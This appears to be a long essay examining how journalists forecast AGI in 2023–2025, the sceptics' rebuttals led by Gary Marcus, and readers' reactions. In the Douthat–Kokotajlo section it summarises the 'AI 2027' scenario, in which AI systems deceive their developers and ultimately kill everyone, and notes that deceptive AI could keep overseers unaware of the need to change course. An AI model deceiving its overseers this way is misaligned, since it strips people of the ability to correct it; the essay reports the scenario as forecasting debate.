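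The headline is vaguer than either sentence. Taipei Times (2025) complained that people who predict AGI often retreat to phrases like "powerful AI", and Klein's episode description uses a similar phrase, "AGI — or something like AGI". The article took Klein and Roose to mean AI that could match a human at almost any individual cognitive task but might still be quite specialised. That is a lower bar than one machine that can do a whole job, and the columns' readers may not have noticed the difference.

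### Roose's reasons

Roose argued that the people building AI believe AGI is close, that the models keep getting better, and that being unready would be worse than preparing too early.

The builders disagreed about the date. Taipei Times reported in April that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all recently said AGI or something like it would arrive within a couple of years, while Hassabis and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was at least five to ten years away. Hassabis had said three to five years in January, so even one person's estimate could vary. Anyone who cites the builders for a date of 2026 is citing the more excited ones. The disagreement weakens Roose's date more than his wider case, because even the low end of the cautious LeCun's range was 2030, which is not long to change a school system or a tax code.

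The best public measurement of how fast the models were improving came out a few days after Roose's column. He can't have relied on it, but it quantifies that part of his argument. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measured the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, defining length as the time the task takes a skilled person. This length had been doubling about every seven months.

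*AI #108*, a newsletter issue from that week, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's attempt to extend the line. He started from one-hour tasks in March 2025. Three doublings, which take 21 months, bring that to eight hours, or a working day. A month of work is about 170 hours, which takes a little over seven doublings, and a year is about 2,000 hours, which takes eleven. Wildeford therefore got day-long tasks in 2027, month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks in 2031.

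The trend supported Roose's claim that models were improving very quickly, but it pointed to AGI by 2026 only if progress sped up or AGI required only fairly short tasks. Some people expected progress to speed up. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the long-run trend probably underestimated progress, because models had begun to use more computing power while working on an answer. Others doubted that the trend was much evidence about AGI. It covered only software, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that outside coding, AI couldn't yet work coherently even for short stretches on jobs like editing a video or organising a happy hour. A system that succeeds half the time is also much less reliable than one an employer could leave unsupervised.

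Roose's argument about preparation is the strongest of the three because it holds even if his date is wrong by many years. If AGI arrives in 2036, a government that started preparing in 2025 will have wasted little and may be glad of the extra time. This is also why he was so hard on sceptics. According to AGIRecord, he accused them of giving people a false sense of security. Casey Newton had made much the same complaint in December.

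### Rothman and the people outside the industry

CJR groups Rothman with Klein, Roose and Newton among several journalists telling readers to pay attention to AGI. His essay, "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?", came out at the start of April. He wanted people outside the tech industry to join the discussion, and he could argue for that without first saying that he used to doubt AI and now believed in it.

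The beach bungalow at the start of Rothman's essay is a good example of a change that everyone expects without having to face it. Developers have built big hotels and condo towers nearby, and in the text that RealClearBooks reprints, Rothman writes that it has "always seemed inevitable" that the bungalows would go too. The owners can keep them just by failing to agree on a sale. People outside the AI companies have no such veto, so the companies will keep building AI if those people say nothing.

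Rothman's argument also didn't depend on a particular date for AGI. He described two futures to David Remnick, and even in the fast one, outsiders have a reason to get involved early, because they won't get a chance later.

### Douthat and the forecaster

On 15 May Douthat published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who quit because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had just released "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Douthat's reaction to it was close to the opposite of a conversion. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) told Kokotajlo that reading the scenario had led to about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts", but he set it aside when tariffs, the new pope and Douthat's own children took over his attention.

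In the scenario, AI becomes good enough in early 2027 to do the job of a software engineer. AI research is largely programming and experiments, so it speeds up, and AI systems soon do all of it. Within a year they are better than the best humans at everything. In the third quarter of 2027 the leading American company finds signs that its systems may be deceiving it, and must choose between an easy fix and a thorough one. The easy fix only hides the problem, and the systems eventually kill everyone. With the thorough fix, people survive and live in great abundance, though hardly anyone has a job and a few people may hold enormous power. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's own guess had moved from 2027 to 2028, which he called "really good news".

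Douthat said he was most sceptical "not of the ultimate scenario, per se, but of the timeline". Having written about zoning, he pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land, factories and supply chains, which humans would control. He said he was "not writing a forecast", but he would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories.

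Kokotajlo found this reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He thought fear of China would push the president to create special zones with no red tape. He noted that the United States had turned car factories into bomber factories in a couple of years during the Second World War, and said superintelligent planners might do something similar in six months.

The newest models also seemed to Douthat to be getting better at maths and physics while making more things up, which might mean that trade-offs will limit progress. He questioned how much power intelligence gives, since an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive but can't control a democracy. He also thought people might simply prefer to deal with people, and said he would hire a human research assistant even though the best models might already be better in some respects. Klein had been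 similarly impressed by Deep Research's work and took it as a sign of what was coming.

Kokotajlo accepted that obstacles were likely and that the link between intelligence and power had to be worked out case by case. His best reply was that delay might not help much. If the economy takes five years to transform instead of one, but the AI systems deceive the people in charge throughout, those people still won't know they need to change course.

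Most of this concerns what happens after superintelligence exists. Douthat put much less pressure on the first step, that AI would replace software engineers by early 2027. Kokotajlo explained that the companies were concentrating on coding, which is a reason to expect programmers' jobs to go before others, but not to expect it by early 2027, so the interview is weak support for the date. It did give readers a named insider whose forecast they could look up and an interviewer who argued back. Klein's anonymous callers gave them less of either.

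### What had changed since 2023

| Piece | When AGI would come | Whose estimate it was | What readers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 4 March | In two to three years | Unnamed callers. Buchanan, by name, expected transformative AI by the end of the decade. | Take it seriously and work out how to prepare |
| Roose, 14 March | In 2026, with a company's claim probably in 2026 or 2027 | His own, based partly on what AI's builders believed | Prepare now, even if it takes until 2036 |
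| Rothman, early April | No date | Nobody's | Join the discussion from outside the industry |
| Douthat, 15 May | Superintelligence in about 2028 | Kokotajlo's | Nothing in particular |

In 2023 Roose relied mainly on his own experience, and anyone could read his transcript. Friedman described a demonstration. By 2025 such encounters had become supporting evidence, and the argument depended much more on what other people believed. Klein had also relied on insiders in 2023, but mostly for their fears and their reasons for carrying on, whereas in 2025 he relied on them for when AGI would arrive. To the columnists' credit, giving dates made their columns easier to check, but readers couldn't check how the insiders who called Klein had arrived at theirs.

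The columnists' demands had also changed since 2023, when Klein wanted humanity either to adapt much faster or to make an enforceable decision to slow AI down. In 2025 he and Roose mainly wanted people to prepare. According to CJR, they and the others were speaking particularly to progressive journalists and policymakers, many of whom the columnists believed had stopped paying attention. Preparing is easier to agree to than slowing down, since it doesn't require any company to stop, but it is also vaguer. Klein admitted in his introduction that "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare", and the measure Buchanan defended most firmly, export controls on chips, was already in force.

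## The sceptics' answer

The day after Klein's interview with Buchanan came out, Gary Marcus published a reply that put the chance of AGI arriving within two to three years at "almost zero". Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had been criticising neural networks in public since 1992 and had sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016. He agreed with Klein that AGI would matter enormously when it came, and he thought Buchanan's definition of it was reasonable. He disagreed about the date, mainly because he thought existing AI lacked four abilities that AGI would need to have reliably.

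### The four missing abilities

**Generalising abstractions.** AGI should be able to apply an abstract rule to new cases, however little they resemble its training examples. Multiplication tests this well because someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. Marcus pointed to a study in which o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed on large numbers, such as a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one. He liked arithmetic as a test because AI companies keep their training data secret, so with most questions outsiders can't tell whether a model has worked out the answer or has already seen something very similar. He granted that OpenAI's o1 did better than its older GPT-4o.

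A chatbot in 2026 can write and run a short program to do the multiplication, so the user gets the right answer. Marcus could object that the program does the generalising, but this objection isn't very strong, because the model has to put the general rule into the program.

**Reasoning over abstractions.** AGI should also be able to draw conclusions from general ideas without making erratic mistakes. Marcus cited research on language models' continuing trouble with reasoning, including work by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. One new article found that GPT models often failed on variations of analogy puzzles they had seemed able to solve.

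The evidence from 2026 counts most heavily against Marcus on this point. Platformer lists disproving an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture among the things AI can now do. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. One discovery doesn't prove that AI is reliable, but Marcus had also written that AI was a "long, long, long way" from the originality of top human scientists, and in mathematics it reached that level about sixteen months later.

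AGI should keep track of particular people and things, and what is true of each, without making anything up. Sydney failed to do this when it invented makers named Alice, Bob and Carol. Marcus cited a recent measure on which models hallucinated 33 percent of the time, though he noted that the rate varied a lot with context. He saw a related failure in OpenAI's video generator Sora, which sometimes violated object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when out of sight.

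Models in 2026 still make things up, and this item on his list has probably held up best. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about this problem, because a mathematician or a computer can check each step of a proof, whereas a chatbot can misstate who someone works for without anything catching the mistake.

**Understanding complex syntax and meaning.** AGI should be able to work out how a sentence's structure determines its meaning. In "The senator whom the reporter praised resigned", the subject of "resigned" is "the senator", although "the reporter" is closer to it. Marcus cited new experiments by Elliot Murphy, himself and others as evidence that language models still had trouble with this.

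Marcus had already been wrong once in this area. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he admits that computers solved Winograd schemas sooner than he had imagined. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where readers need to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" means. By 2026 models could follow pages of instructions and write long programs from them. One Platformer writer recalled that an AI had written their usual section of the newsletter and that it "went pretty well". Specially constructed sentences may still confuse a model, but not much office work depends on them.

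### Why he didn't expect them all at once

Marcus had published the same list in his first book, *The Algebraic Mind*, in 2001. A quarter of a century later, he wrote, nobody had a principled solution to even one of the four problems. He saw three possibilities:

1. Researchers solve everything more or less overnight.
2. They solve some of the problems in two or three years and the others later.
3. AGI is impossible.

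He thought the second was by far the most plausible. He compared the first to a Sidney Harris cartoon in which a miracle fills the gap in a scientist's equations. He saw no reason to think any of the problems was unsolvable in principle.

Marcus doesn't put numbers on this, but suppose each problem had a one-in-three chance of being solved within three years. The chance of solving all four would be 1 in 81 if progress on one did nothing for the others, but 1 in 3 if a single advance would solve them all. So the odds depend heavily on whether the problems are separate, and there was already some evidence that they weren't. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models got better at arithmetic, everyday reasoning and language all at once, without a separate breakthrough for each.

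His argument also depends on the word "principled". Marcus wanted a design that would rule out a whole class of errors, and he had long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Most of the progress since then has come from training language models further and giving them tools, so he could still say that nobody has solved his problems properly. But Buchanan defines AGI by what a system can do, so a machine that met that definition through inelegant fixes would still count.

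### The evidence Klein left out

Marcus thought that Klein, and to a lesser extent Buchanan, had mostly just assumed that AGI was imminent. Besides the news reports that OpenAI's Orion project was in trouble, he listed a good deal of evidence that they never discussed:

- OpenAI had apparently meant Orion to become GPT-5 but released it as GPT-4.5. It got very mixed reviews and cost far more than its competitors.
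- xAI's Grok 3 was 15 times the size of Grok 2, and people generally found it disappointing.
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and the investor Marc Andreessen had both suggested that simply making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. Nadella had also acknowledged that AI had so far had little effect on GDP.
- Some reviews of Deep Research were scathing. Colin Fraser, who deliberately looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's o3 model, told Marcus that it had "failed miserably" whenever he could verify the answer. Even the most enthusiastic reviewers of Deep Research saw no originality in such systems.
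- The industry had a long history of overpromising. Most of the United States still had no driverless cars after a decade of promises.

Klein's listeners should have heard some of this, especially since the episode's title said that the government *knew* AGI was coming. Still, the first three items are mostly about one way of improving AI, training bigger models on more data. Reasoning models offered another way, and OpenAI had been selling them for months. Marcus had allowed for something like this in December, when he told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute". He may well have been right that size alone would stop producing gains but wrong about how long it would take to find something else that worked. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he is still arguing that the field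 is quietly giving up on the "just scale it" hypothesis.

Marcus was also answering Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who had suggested on X that leaders weren't taking the possibility of AGI seriously. Marcus found this absurd, given how many powerful people already believed in it. He thought leaders were neglecting the possibility that AGI isn't close, and he worried that governments were making expensive policy on the assumption that it is.

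### "Fake and sucks" against "real and dangerous"

Marcus had faced much of the same criticism three months earlier, as the main target of Newton's essay "The phony comforts of AI skepticism". Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. External critics, who write about AI in newsletters and on social media, think it "is fake and sucks". Internal critics, who build or study it, think it "is real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them.

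In Platformer's account, the first camp argues that language models only predict text and don't understand concepts, so they can't become superintelligent. It sees diminishing returns from making the models bigger, considers these limits permanent, and concludes that the companies will probably never recoup their investment. Newton associated this view with Marcus but conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

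Newton's best argument was that people like Marcus focus on what AI does worst while its builders are improving what it does best. Marcus had once published lists of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 got them all right. Marcus replied by email that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples and that the models would still "miss slight variations". Testing this requires new variations written after a model's training has ended, and the article on analogies suggests that in early 2025 Marcus still had a point. But his explanation can't cover every result since then, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because nobody had published one for a model to copy.

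In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his first public reply, Marcus called the two camps a false dichotomy. He argued that an AI can be both stupid and dangerous, since a program with no regard for facts is useful for propaganda, and an army might use one that hallucinates to choose targets. He said he had always expected AGI to come, "just not soon", and had told Newton so before the essay came out. Newton does report, later in the essay, that Marcus believes powerful AI will arrive. Marcus also suspected that several of the achievements on Newton's list had come from special-purpose systems rather than language models. Friedman had blurred the same distinction in 2023, when he went from AlphaFold to ChatGPT in one sentence.

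Edward Ongweso Jr., a technology writer, was harsher in his reply, "The phony comforts of useful idiots", published in his newsletter, The Tech Bubble. In extracts reproduced by aramzs (2024) in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, he argues that Newton's framework leaves out money, harms and technical detail "in favor of press releases and product launches". Newton had cited the number of ChatGPT users and the industry's planned spending. Ongweso asked why people were using these products, which employers were introducing them, and what the quarter of a trillion dollars was for.

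These are good questions, but Newton used the numbers to support a fairly modest claim, that generative AI would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. Investors can also lose money on a technology that is real. In 2026 Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* included the advice "Think railroads, not crypto".

The most useful reply came from Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who generally admires Newton's reporting. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* describes two ways a technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected results at a larger scale, which is roughly what worried Newton. Or it can spread into important institutions even though it doesn't work well enough.

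Karpf's example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 The New York Times covered a debate about whether it invaded people's privacy, in which people took for granted that it worked. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found ShotSpotter wasted New York officers' time. By then police departments had spent millions on it. Karpf thought generative AI worked better than ShotSpotter, but its makers were also promising far more. He considers "this cannot actually replace your radiologist" a serious criticism, quite different from calling the technology fake.

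Karpf also asked whose wrong predictions deserve some leeway. He admitted that sceptics had kept announcing things AI couldn't do and then moving on when it did them. But Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars for over a decade. Karpf's rule is to be less forgiving the more power and money there is behind a prediction. That is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinise, but not to judge which predictions are likely to be true.

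Paris Marx, another critic of the industry, disagreed with Newton and Marcus. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" and objects that Marcus believes in it too. Marx also recalls that Newton regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency. In Marx's view, Newton was again telling readers that the sceptics were wrong.

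### Riley's nine kinds of sceptic

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, thought Newton had misunderstood who the sceptics were and what they believed. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorted them into eight groups and gave his friend Marcus a category to himself.

| Kind of sceptic | What they think | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning and at new kinds of problem. Making them bigger won't produce AGI. | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
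| Neuroscientists and linguists | A model can be fluent without understanding what it writes. | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential to being human. | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
| Critics of AI in schools | It tempts students to skip the thinking that school is for. | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Scholars of society and culture | Powerful people have long used technology to oppress others, and AI continues this. | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
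| Neo-Luddites | AI is a bad business and bad for workers. | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| Sceptics of AI doom | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but it won't kill everyone. | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical sceptics | It's worth finding out how these systems work and where they fail. | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser |
| Gary Marcus | He belongs in several of these groups. | |

Riley asked whether the members of each of the eight groups think AI is fake or sucks, and answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the people behind the website Pivot to AI, all of whom Riley counts as neo-Luddites. Willison (2024) linked to the post and accepted being classed as a technical sceptic.

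Riley's list shows that little of this criticism is about when AGI will arrive. A novelist could believe that AGI is two years away and object to it all the more. The cognitive scientists' and Marcus's doubts bear most directly on what Klein and Roose predicted in 2025, and neither columnist could refute them by showing that AI is useful.

### Newton's follow-up and the podcast's critics

Newton answered within days in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, an article for paying subscribers. Most public accounts of its argument come from its critics, so they should be read with some caution. According to Karpf, Newton still thought the division into two camps was fair and that the sceptics were kidding themselves. Disconnect adds that he cited his own reporting on deepfakes to show that he wasn't ignoring AI's present harms.

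Newton had accused sceptics of intellectual dishonesty and had written that few of them were interested in whether scaling would lead to superintelligence. This angered Marcus, who had been writing about that question since the first post of his newsletter. He challenged Newton to invite him, Ongweso and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane onto *Hard Fork* to debate it.

Newton and Roose did bring critics onto the show seven months later, though none of those three. Hard Fork's *Trump Fights ‘Woke’ A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* (2025) was about whether the hosts hyped AI too much and played down its harms. The critics were Merchant, Max Read, the Berkeley professor Alison Gopnik, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, and Ross Douthat. Merchant had urged the hosts to invite more critics. In Blood in the Machine's *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, he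 recalls Roose joking that he would do it only if he could brand Merchant with "FEEL THE AGI", and Merchant agreed on the condition that he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT".

The hosts played recorded messages from the critics and defended their approach. In *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, Long (2025) thought they had used the segment to "bat off" criticism and explain why they were right, and that most of the critics' points never came up again in later episodes. Long was already losing patience with the podcast, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the segment let several named critics speak for themselves, which most of the columns didn't do.

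### Hype, backlash and backlash to the backlash

In January 2025, between Newton's essay and Klein's interview, the statistician and writer Nate Silver published "It's time to come to grips with AI", which made a similar complaint about the political left. Read quotes his view that the left was "totally out to lunch" on AI. Silver pointed out that Bernie Sanders had tweeted about AI only once, in passing, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez only once, about deepfakes. He found left-wing intellectuals smugly dismissive.

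Silver had a point about the politicians, but some writers on the left had been thinking about AI for years and were asking a different question. Merchant, in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that for 200 years what management can do with a machine, such as justify layoffs or sell worse goods more cheaply, has mattered more than how powerful the machine is. The general charge against the left hasn't gone away, though. In Tech Won't Save Us' *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, the host jokingly asks why the left hates technology so much, and Jackson replies by asking whether the host has ever owned a printer.

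Read counted Newton, Silver and Klein as part of the backlash to the AI backlash. The first backlash had followed social media posts predicting that AI would wipe out many office jobs within 24 months, and a run of terrible AI products. People in creative fields who admitted using AI drew intense criticism. By early 2025, Roose was writing of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously", and Read was seeing more people push back against AI's fiercest critics.

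Read thought some of this was deserved. AI's answers had become much more reliable since 2022 and often came with sources users could check. People with no stake in the technology had found real uses for it, and he used it himself to clean up transcripts. He hoped wider use would help sceptics, because people who use AI regularly learn where it fails.

Read was less impressed by Deep Research. Klein had told Buchanan that its report on the Madisonian constitutional system was at least as good as the median of what his teams could produce in days. Read quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who warned that people were now "wowed by the 'report' format", much as they had once been wowed by chatbots' fluency, and were underestimating how hard it is to check a ten-page paper. Read also noticed that Klein's example was about replacing the people who work for him, and wrote that AI "has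 a way of making people think like bosses".

Read found it hard to tell whom these columns were answering. Newton named Marcus, then partly took it back. Silver seemed to be responding to two tweets, and Klein named nobody. Read told CJR that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were plainly not sceptics, but that people probably replied that AI was a scam every time Roose posted about it. Someone receiving those replies could easily imagine that most sceptics were like that.

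The dismissive sceptics in Roose's replies were real. Karpf cheerfully admitted that a search of his own posts would turn up some version of "AI is fake and it sucks". But he and the others had also made careful arguments at length, and a columnist who answers only the jokes has not addressed those arguments. Klein already knew one of these critics, Marcus, who had been a guest on his podcast two years before.

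## How readers responded

Most people who responded to the columns were not professional critics but readers who left comments, wrote blog posts or argued in online forums. Their responses are good evidence of which objections and worries the columns raised, but not of how many readers shared them, because annoyed readers are probably more likely to respond than readers who mildly agree.

### Responses to the 2023 columns

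Ezra Klein's "This Changes Everything" persuaded at least one weary reader. Five days after the column, Bownds (2023) wrote in *Is the hype over A.I. justified?* that everyone was tired of the hysteria about programs like ChatGPT. He was still inclined to agree with Sundar Pichai about how profound AI would be, and he copied long extracts from Klein for his own readers.

Bownds concentrated on Klein's discussion of the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, whose book he was already reading. The argument is that people long justified their dominance over animals by their superior minds, but now that computers beat them on one mental test after another, people insist that what matters is the ability to feel, which they share with animals. Bownds's extracts leave out the survey of AI researchers and nearly everything Klein had heard in the Bay Area, so the testimony in the column may not have been what persuaded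 him.

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, was harsher on Thomas Friedman. Its article pretends to defend him against the "second-rate scribblers" who mock his prose, claiming that no chatbot could ever replace such a writer. It imitates his mangled proverbs, warning that these critics "have all buttered their bread and will now have to lie in it." Friedman's column opens with a conversation, as many of his do, and Jacobin calls it "a sprawling free jazz riff" about AI and *The Wizard of Oz*. Jacobin says its message is the same one found throughout his work, that profound but vaguely defined things are happening faster and faster and the old formulas will no longer do.

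The joke is about Friedman's writing, not GPT-4, but it contains a fair point about his testimony. A columnist who often announces a new era after a conversation might well have done so after Mundie's demonstration even if GPT-4 had been much less important than Mundie thought. Friedman's amazement is therefore weaker evidence than the same reaction from someone who is rarely amazed.

### Comments on Roose's 2025 column

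Ludditus' blog post *Not everyone is dumb regarding AI. But many are* reprinted 27 reader comments on Kevin Roose's "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", most of them sceptical. The blogger was not neutral, and filed ten of the comments under "Realism" and three under "On ketamine". The selection can't show what share of Times readers believed Roose, but it includes some who agreed with him.

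Several commenters criticized the list of beliefs that opened Roose's column. One in Minneapolis counted eleven uses of "I believe" and compared the list to the Nicene Creed. Another wondered if an AI had written it. A third wrote that "I believe" does not equal "Here's the evidence." The last criticism is a little unfair, because Roose did go on to give evidence. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9 percent on a set of very hard competition maths problems, and its reasoning model o1, released several months later, scored 74 percent, though scores like these don't show when AGI will arrive.

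Commenters repeatedly cited past disappointments, including cold fusion, cryptocurrency and especially driverless cars. A reader in Colorado recalled hearing 15 years earlier that driverless cars would be standard within a few years, and argued that experts tend to assume steady or exponential progress although most technologies plateau. Another reader wrote that "we will be just fine with AI" as long as nobody does anything crazy like letting it control our cars.

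Some commenters had relevant experience, and they disagreed with one another:

- A reader at a major tech company wrote that AI helped with programming but couldn't build complex systems, and that AGI would probably never happen. ("I could be wrong.")
- Someone replied, "give it a year or two", which turned out to be a good guess about programming.
- A reader who worked in AI agreed with Roose completely and expected society to split into people who embrace AI and people who ignore it.
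- An enthusiastic user in Seattle liked AI for writing code and summarising meetings but couldn't see what would ever repay the cost of training the models.

The reader who worked in AI had written that society wasn't prepared for AGI. Another reader, joe, replied that "even the skeptics mostly believe that." The disagreement was over Roose's claim that AGI would come "in the next TWO YEARS", which joe doubted because of the hype from chief executives and technologists' poor record at making predictions.

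The commenters who worried about jobs mostly assumed the forecast was right. One asked who would be able to buy anything if most people were out of work. Another, noting that some people want Americans to have more babies, asked, "What will all these babies do for work?" Some comments also touched on the politics of March 2025. A reader who agreed with Roose about the pace of AI said he would eagerly vote for an AI to run the country, and the tech worker who thought AGI would probably never exist also suggested replacing the president with one.

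### Readers who thought the columns too mild

A few readers thought that if Roose was right, he was much too calm about it. One in Maine cited his admission that AGI might turn out to be terrible for humanity, and argued that people should therefore stop developing it, because by the time they find out it will be too late to change course. A reader in Baltimore wrote that treaties had limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but saw "absolutely no chance" of an international agreement on AI before AGI arrived.

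Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan met a similar response on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of superintelligence. A member posted a link to it under the Times headline, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, and later edited the title to make clear that they weren't endorsing it. The first commenter disputed the headline, writing, "Well, clearly it doesn't."

One commenter argued that the government couldn't have understood the AI companies, which were openly saying they would build something like a god and upend the balance of power. The commenter reasoned that a government that believed them would immediately nationalise the companies or ban their work, even if it saw no risk of AI itself taking over, and the government had done neither. The commenter was "very skeptical" of the companies' statements, but thought it unreasonable to put the chance of superintelligence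 by 2028 below 10 percent, and considered 10 percent enough to justify drastic action.

A reader of Read's newsletter, a tech worker on "the Luddite side of things", had heard Klein press Buchanan about why nobody seemed to have planned for the disruption AGI would cause. The reader thought the obvious answer was that neither Buchanan nor his colleagues really believed in it. This reader took the government's inaction as a sign that the forecast was as empty as the old promises of self-driving cars, whereas the LessWrong commenter, who had made almost the same inference, saw a frightening failure to grasp the danger.

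Both commenters were probably too quick to judge. Governments often fail to act on dangers that their own officials believe in. (One of Roose's commenters wrote only, "Meanwhile, climate change.") Buchanan could have sincerely expected AGI within a few years and still lacked the legal powers, the votes in Congress or an agreed plan. Nationalising AGI would also give the government control of it, while a ban would stop anyone from having it, so an official who was sure AGI was coming could reasonably be unsure which to choose. Even so, the commenters had a point. People who expect an upheaval within three years usually do something about it, and most of what the Biden administration asked of AI companies was voluntary.

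Others on LessWrong objected to the words "the government". One pointed out that Buchanan was describing the previous administration and that the new one was deliberately breaking with it. This commenter thought Vice President JD Vance seemed to believe that AI would be extremely powerful and that it needed no safety measures. Another thought the government was too large and incoherent to know anything more complicated than a few headlines. That led to an argument about whether governments are conscious. The discussion then turned to the Eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*, which one commenter noted had looked straight at the Fellowship without guessing that they meant to destroy the ring.

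LessWrong attracts people who already take superintelligence seriously, so their reaction is a poor guide to public opinion. It does show how Klein's interview looked to some people who already thought AGI mattered.

### The "social penalty"

Roose complained of a "social penalty" for his opinions in the week of Klein's interview, when he shared a post by the writer Matt Yglesias that showed part of Klein's piece. Read attributed the complaint to spiteful banter on social media. The leading technology columnists were, as Read told CJR, "unquestionably non-skeptics", so the supposedly penalized opinion was the usual one among people with Roose's kind of job.

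Roose and Read were describing different groups of people. Roose got a lot of abuse online, but a few months earlier he had written that the mood in San Francisco had shifted and that people at parties had asked him twice in one month, "are you feeling the AGI?" Among those people, any social penalty probably fell on those who didn't believe AGI was near.

Other journalists may have been harder to persuade. Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read for CJR, suggested that they tend to doubt AI reflexively because they don't want it to replace them. Read thought they also had good reason to distrust the tech industry. In the past twenty years they had lived through heavy venture capital investment in digital media and then the "pivot to video", both of which he thought had made the business worse. These experiences explain why a journalist might resent Roose's columns, but they aren't evidence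 that his forecast was wrong.

The most hostile responses came from Defector, a sports and culture site run by its writers. *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* begins with a post in which Roose wrote that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". The essay suggests that he was trying to lump all his informed critics together with a handful of cranks. Its theory is that Roose sincerely thinks everyone is just trying to pick winners, and that he is betting on "the very rich and very powerful men" behind AI, as he did with cryptocurrency. *Only Kevin Roose's Editors Despise Him More Than I Do*, also in Defector, objects to a single word in his article on whether AI systems might have a welfare of their own. The Times had let him write that such systems were growing more "intelligent".

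Outsiders can't check a theory about Roose's motives. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that AGI is far away, because someone who tries to pick winners will sometimes succeed. The Defector pieces do show that the social penalty was real, but there is much less sign of a professional one. After a decade as a columnist at the Times, Roose became a contributing writer at The Atlantic and started a podcast in partnership with NPR.

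### The reception of *The AGI Chronicles*

Roose's book about the race to build AGI, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out on 6 October 2026. In its NetGalley description (2026), the publisher promises more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as unpublished company documents. The book was an instant New York Times bestseller, according to Roose's website, but sales don't show whether it changed readers' minds.

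Publishers Weekly and Kirkus, both trade magazines, gave *The AGI Chronicles* starred reviews. Macmillan Library's *Starred Review Roundup (9/2/2026)* (2026), a marketing page for librarians, quotes Publishers Weekly calling the book "clear-eyed, deeply reported, and brisk" and Kirkus calling it the best single explainer of how AI came about and what might happen next. The publisher chose these quotations. The summary on Kirkus Reviews' *The AGI Chronicles* is less enthusiastic, describing a decade in which "computational statistics morphed into AI—for better or for worse."

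Much of the praise was for the story. Walter Isaacson admired how Roose conveyed "a new world being born", as well as the drama and bitter rivalries. David Pierce of The Verge valued the account of how a few executives and their relationships became so important, and The Atlantic ran an excerpt about the feud between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. A reader could enjoy all of this and still think AGI was decades away. In his advance praise, the futurist Ray Kurzweil insists that AI "is not an alien invasion", but the publisher's description on the same page refers to "a new, alien form of intelligence".

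Roose got plenty of airtime on radio and television, but this is evidence of publicity more than of what anyone thought of his book, and NPR was also his business partner. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) presented the book as a reminder that tech executives had been fighting about rogue AI for a decade or more before that year's warnings. KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) still had to define AGI for listeners. Its introduction said that ordinary AI can find a recipe, whereas AGI "can write its own recipe", draft a contract and drive a car. By that account, the chatbots of 2023 were already partway to AGI.

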